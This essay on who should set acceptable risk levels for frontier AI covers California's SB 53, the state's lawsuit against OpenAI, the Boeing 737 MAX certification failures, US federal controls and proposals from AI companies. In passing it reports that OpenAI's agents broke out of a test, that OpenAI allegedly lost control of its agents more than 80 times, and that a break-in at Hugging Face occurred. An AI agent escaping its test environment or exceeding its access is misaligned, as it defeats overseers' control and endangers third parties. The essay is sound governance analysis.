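OpenAI's wording makes this dispute hard to settle. The company wrote that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". OpenAI could cite those phrases to defend leaving the tiers out. The legal duty to publish a summary of each assessment is firmer. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control under the framework, it owed the public a summary of the result. If it didn't, it would have to explain why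 an assessment wasn't appropriate for a model released weeks after its agents had broken out of a test.

### What California did about it

The attorney general's office declined in February to confirm or deny any investigation, and it doesn't seem to have brought a public case on either complaint. It did act on the break-in, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

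In November the California Department of Justice sued OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

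The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. This choice affects who sets the tolerance. Under SB 53, the state compares a company's conduct with the company's own promise. In a nuisance case, a court decides whether the conduct interfered unreasonably with the public, so a company can lose even if it kept every promise. But the court rules after the harm, and engineers get little guidance beforehand about what counts as reasonable.

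### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

Suppose two companies test whether similar models help novices plan a biological attack, and both models triple the novices' scores. The first company had promised to withhold any model that more than doubled scores, while the second had promised "appropriate safeguards". If both release their models, only the first has clearly broken its framework, which gives it a reason to make its next one as vague as its competitor's.

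Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 lets companies choose the rules and only requires them to "follow through". A company that makes clear promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The penalties are modest. Forlini puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost far more, and clear promises also leave a company more exposed to both.

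Companies also have some incentives to write precise frameworks. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The EU Code requires measurable tiers, and Stelling and colleagues publicly give vague frameworks low scores. Companies may also want precise rules for their own staff. It is unclear whether these incentives outweigh the legal incentive to be vague, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the leading frameworks were already vague before it.

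California could reduce the problem without setting a risk tolerance itself. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be. It could require each company to name, for every threshold, a test result that would stop a release. Each company would still set its own limit, but it could no longer avoid liability by leaving that limit unspecified.

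### A public target with private judgments: the 737 MAX

If a regulator sets a numerical limit but the company decides how to apply it, the company still influences how much risk is allowed. Boeing's 737 MAX, the aircraft in two crashes that killed 346 people, had to meet the aviation limits described above. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote those limits but relied on Boeing for many of the judgments that determined which limit applied.

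The aircraft had a new system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing had to decide how bad it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so it classified the failure in normal flight as "major". The permitted rate for each type of failure depends on this classification:

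| Classification | Permitted rate per flight-hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing classified an MCAS failure as "major" rather than "catastrophic", which made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times higher and allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while the crew struggled with several alarms at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced those alarms. The FAA's target of 1 in a billion for catastrophic failures did not change during this time. JPMorgan had similarly loosened its limit by changing how it measured risk, although its new model only halved the measured risk.

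The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. By November 2016, the agency had handed over 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the responding employees in this role said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful late in the design, and some FAA staff who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

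After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the flight-control software. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA had the estimate and the authority to ground the fleet, but it accepted a risk far above its own published target, at least temporarily.

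Congress tightened the rules in 2020. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on critical new systems. It still delegates a lot, because doing all the work itself would be very expensive. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

An AI regulator would depend on developers at least as heavily. Even if Congress had written OpenAI's rule into law, requiring extra safeguards for any model with high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, OpenAI would still have used its own proxy tests to decide in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. To control the limit in practice, a regulator has to make the few most important judgments itself, such as which tier a model belongs in, and have staff who can repeat the tests behind them.

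### US federal practice in 2026

The US federal government took a more direct role in 2026 but did not publish a limit. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order included a disclaimer that it imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

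In October, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

A government that can make a company withdraw a model is partly setting the risk tolerance. But a company can't design safeguards to meet an unpublished standard. Outsiders can't tell what changed in the 19 days before Anthropic's models came back, or whether a competitor's model with the same abilities would have been treated the same way. The NRC and HSE explained their figures in public documents, and the inquiry inspector had wanted HSE's figures published so that anyone could challenge them. Secrecy about the details of a weapons test makes sense, but secrecy about how much danger the government will accept is harder to defend.

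### Who should own the limit

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to define how much risk from AI is acceptable, since the risk falls on the public. Jackson (2026) made a similar argument in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published in the newsletter Transformer the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. He approved of the decision but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. Some users had responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson thought companies that were further behind had huge incentives to ignore safety concerns. A government that could assess models and block their release would not have to rely on each company's good intentions.

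*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that government, academia and civil society should help set risk thresholds as well as check them. It points out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the only judges of their own products' safety. It also argues that thresholds need a margin for uncertainty, and that groups funded almost entirely by the leading developers can't count as independent.

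The strongest practical objection to regulators setting the limit is that companies know far more about their models than officials do and can pay experts much more. A regulator with weak staff may copy the industry's proposals, which leaves companies setting the limit, or ban things it doesn't understand. This objection is stronger for measuring risk than for deciding how much is acceptable. HSE didn't need to know more than reactor designers to decide that the public should bear a tenth of the risk that workers do.

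Political misuse is a more serious problem with having government set the limit. Officials could use safety as a pretext to punish a company they dislike, or loosen a limit to please one they favour. Even long-established regulators face political pressure. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the cautious assumptions behind its radiation limits and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A month later he dismissed one of its commissioners. Such pressure is easier to see when a regulator has to publish its limit, give written reasons and allow appeals, though these requirements don't prevent it.

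Detailed tests written into law could also be useless by the time they took effect. The NRC took four years to get from a draft to its final safety goals, which is as long as ChatGPT has existed. A limit on harm would last much longer, because a thousand deaths are as bad in 2030 as in 2026. This suggests that lawmakers could set the level of harm and its acceptable probability, and let a specialist body revise the tests.

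A company could still be more careful than a public limit requires. As with several vetoes inside a company, the strictest limit applies, so OpenAI could still cancel a model that a regulator had cleared. But a company would lose the power to release a model when the regulator refuses. Much of the argument about private control is about whether companies should keep that power and whether officials would use their veto well.

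By late 2026, AI companies were themselves proposing to give up some of their control. On 15 October, Anthropic wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, whose working group was considering how to strengthen the state's AI laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed having independent evaluators work inside the leading companies and report risks to the attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could halt a model's release, its internal use or further work on it. Companies would pay for the evaluators through a state-run fund, which would remove the usual conflict of interest in auditing. Five days later, OpenAI recommended auditors inside companies and shutdown controls but not court orders to block models.

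In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined national legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable because large companies can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a small one, but it is more about who the rules should cover than whether to have them.

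OpenAI's proposal at the end of the month relies on agreement between developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could rise as safety improves and as people become more capable. OpenAI suggests judging when a model has reached a limit by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*). Perplexity could give companies a common signal that a model needs closer examination, but reviewers couldn't tell from it whether the model was safe.

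| Arrangement | Who would judge the risk | Who could stop a model | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal practice since June | Federal officials | Commerce Department, through export controls | None published |
| Anthropic's letter to California | Evaluators and the attorney general | A court | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm, with no figure |
| Amodei's national plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government, for risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
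| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | First threshold not yet chosen |

A shared threshold would reduce what a developer loses by holding back, but it would not make the limit legitimate, because the companies that profit from the risk would still write it. The weakness of Anthropic's proposal is that the statute would contain no figure, so a judge who had to decide whether a risk is "serious" would be setting the tolerance in that case, probably within days and on evidence from experts who disagree.

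The British approach could fill part of that gap. A legislature could set an upper limit for the worst harms and require developers to reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable, with the burden of proof on the company. Even if nobody could yet measure the risk well enough to apply the limit, a court could ask why a developer hadn't adopted a safeguard that its competitors used at modest cost. OpenAI extended monitoring to all its cybersecurity tests only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Under this approach, it would have had to explain why it hadn't done so earlier.
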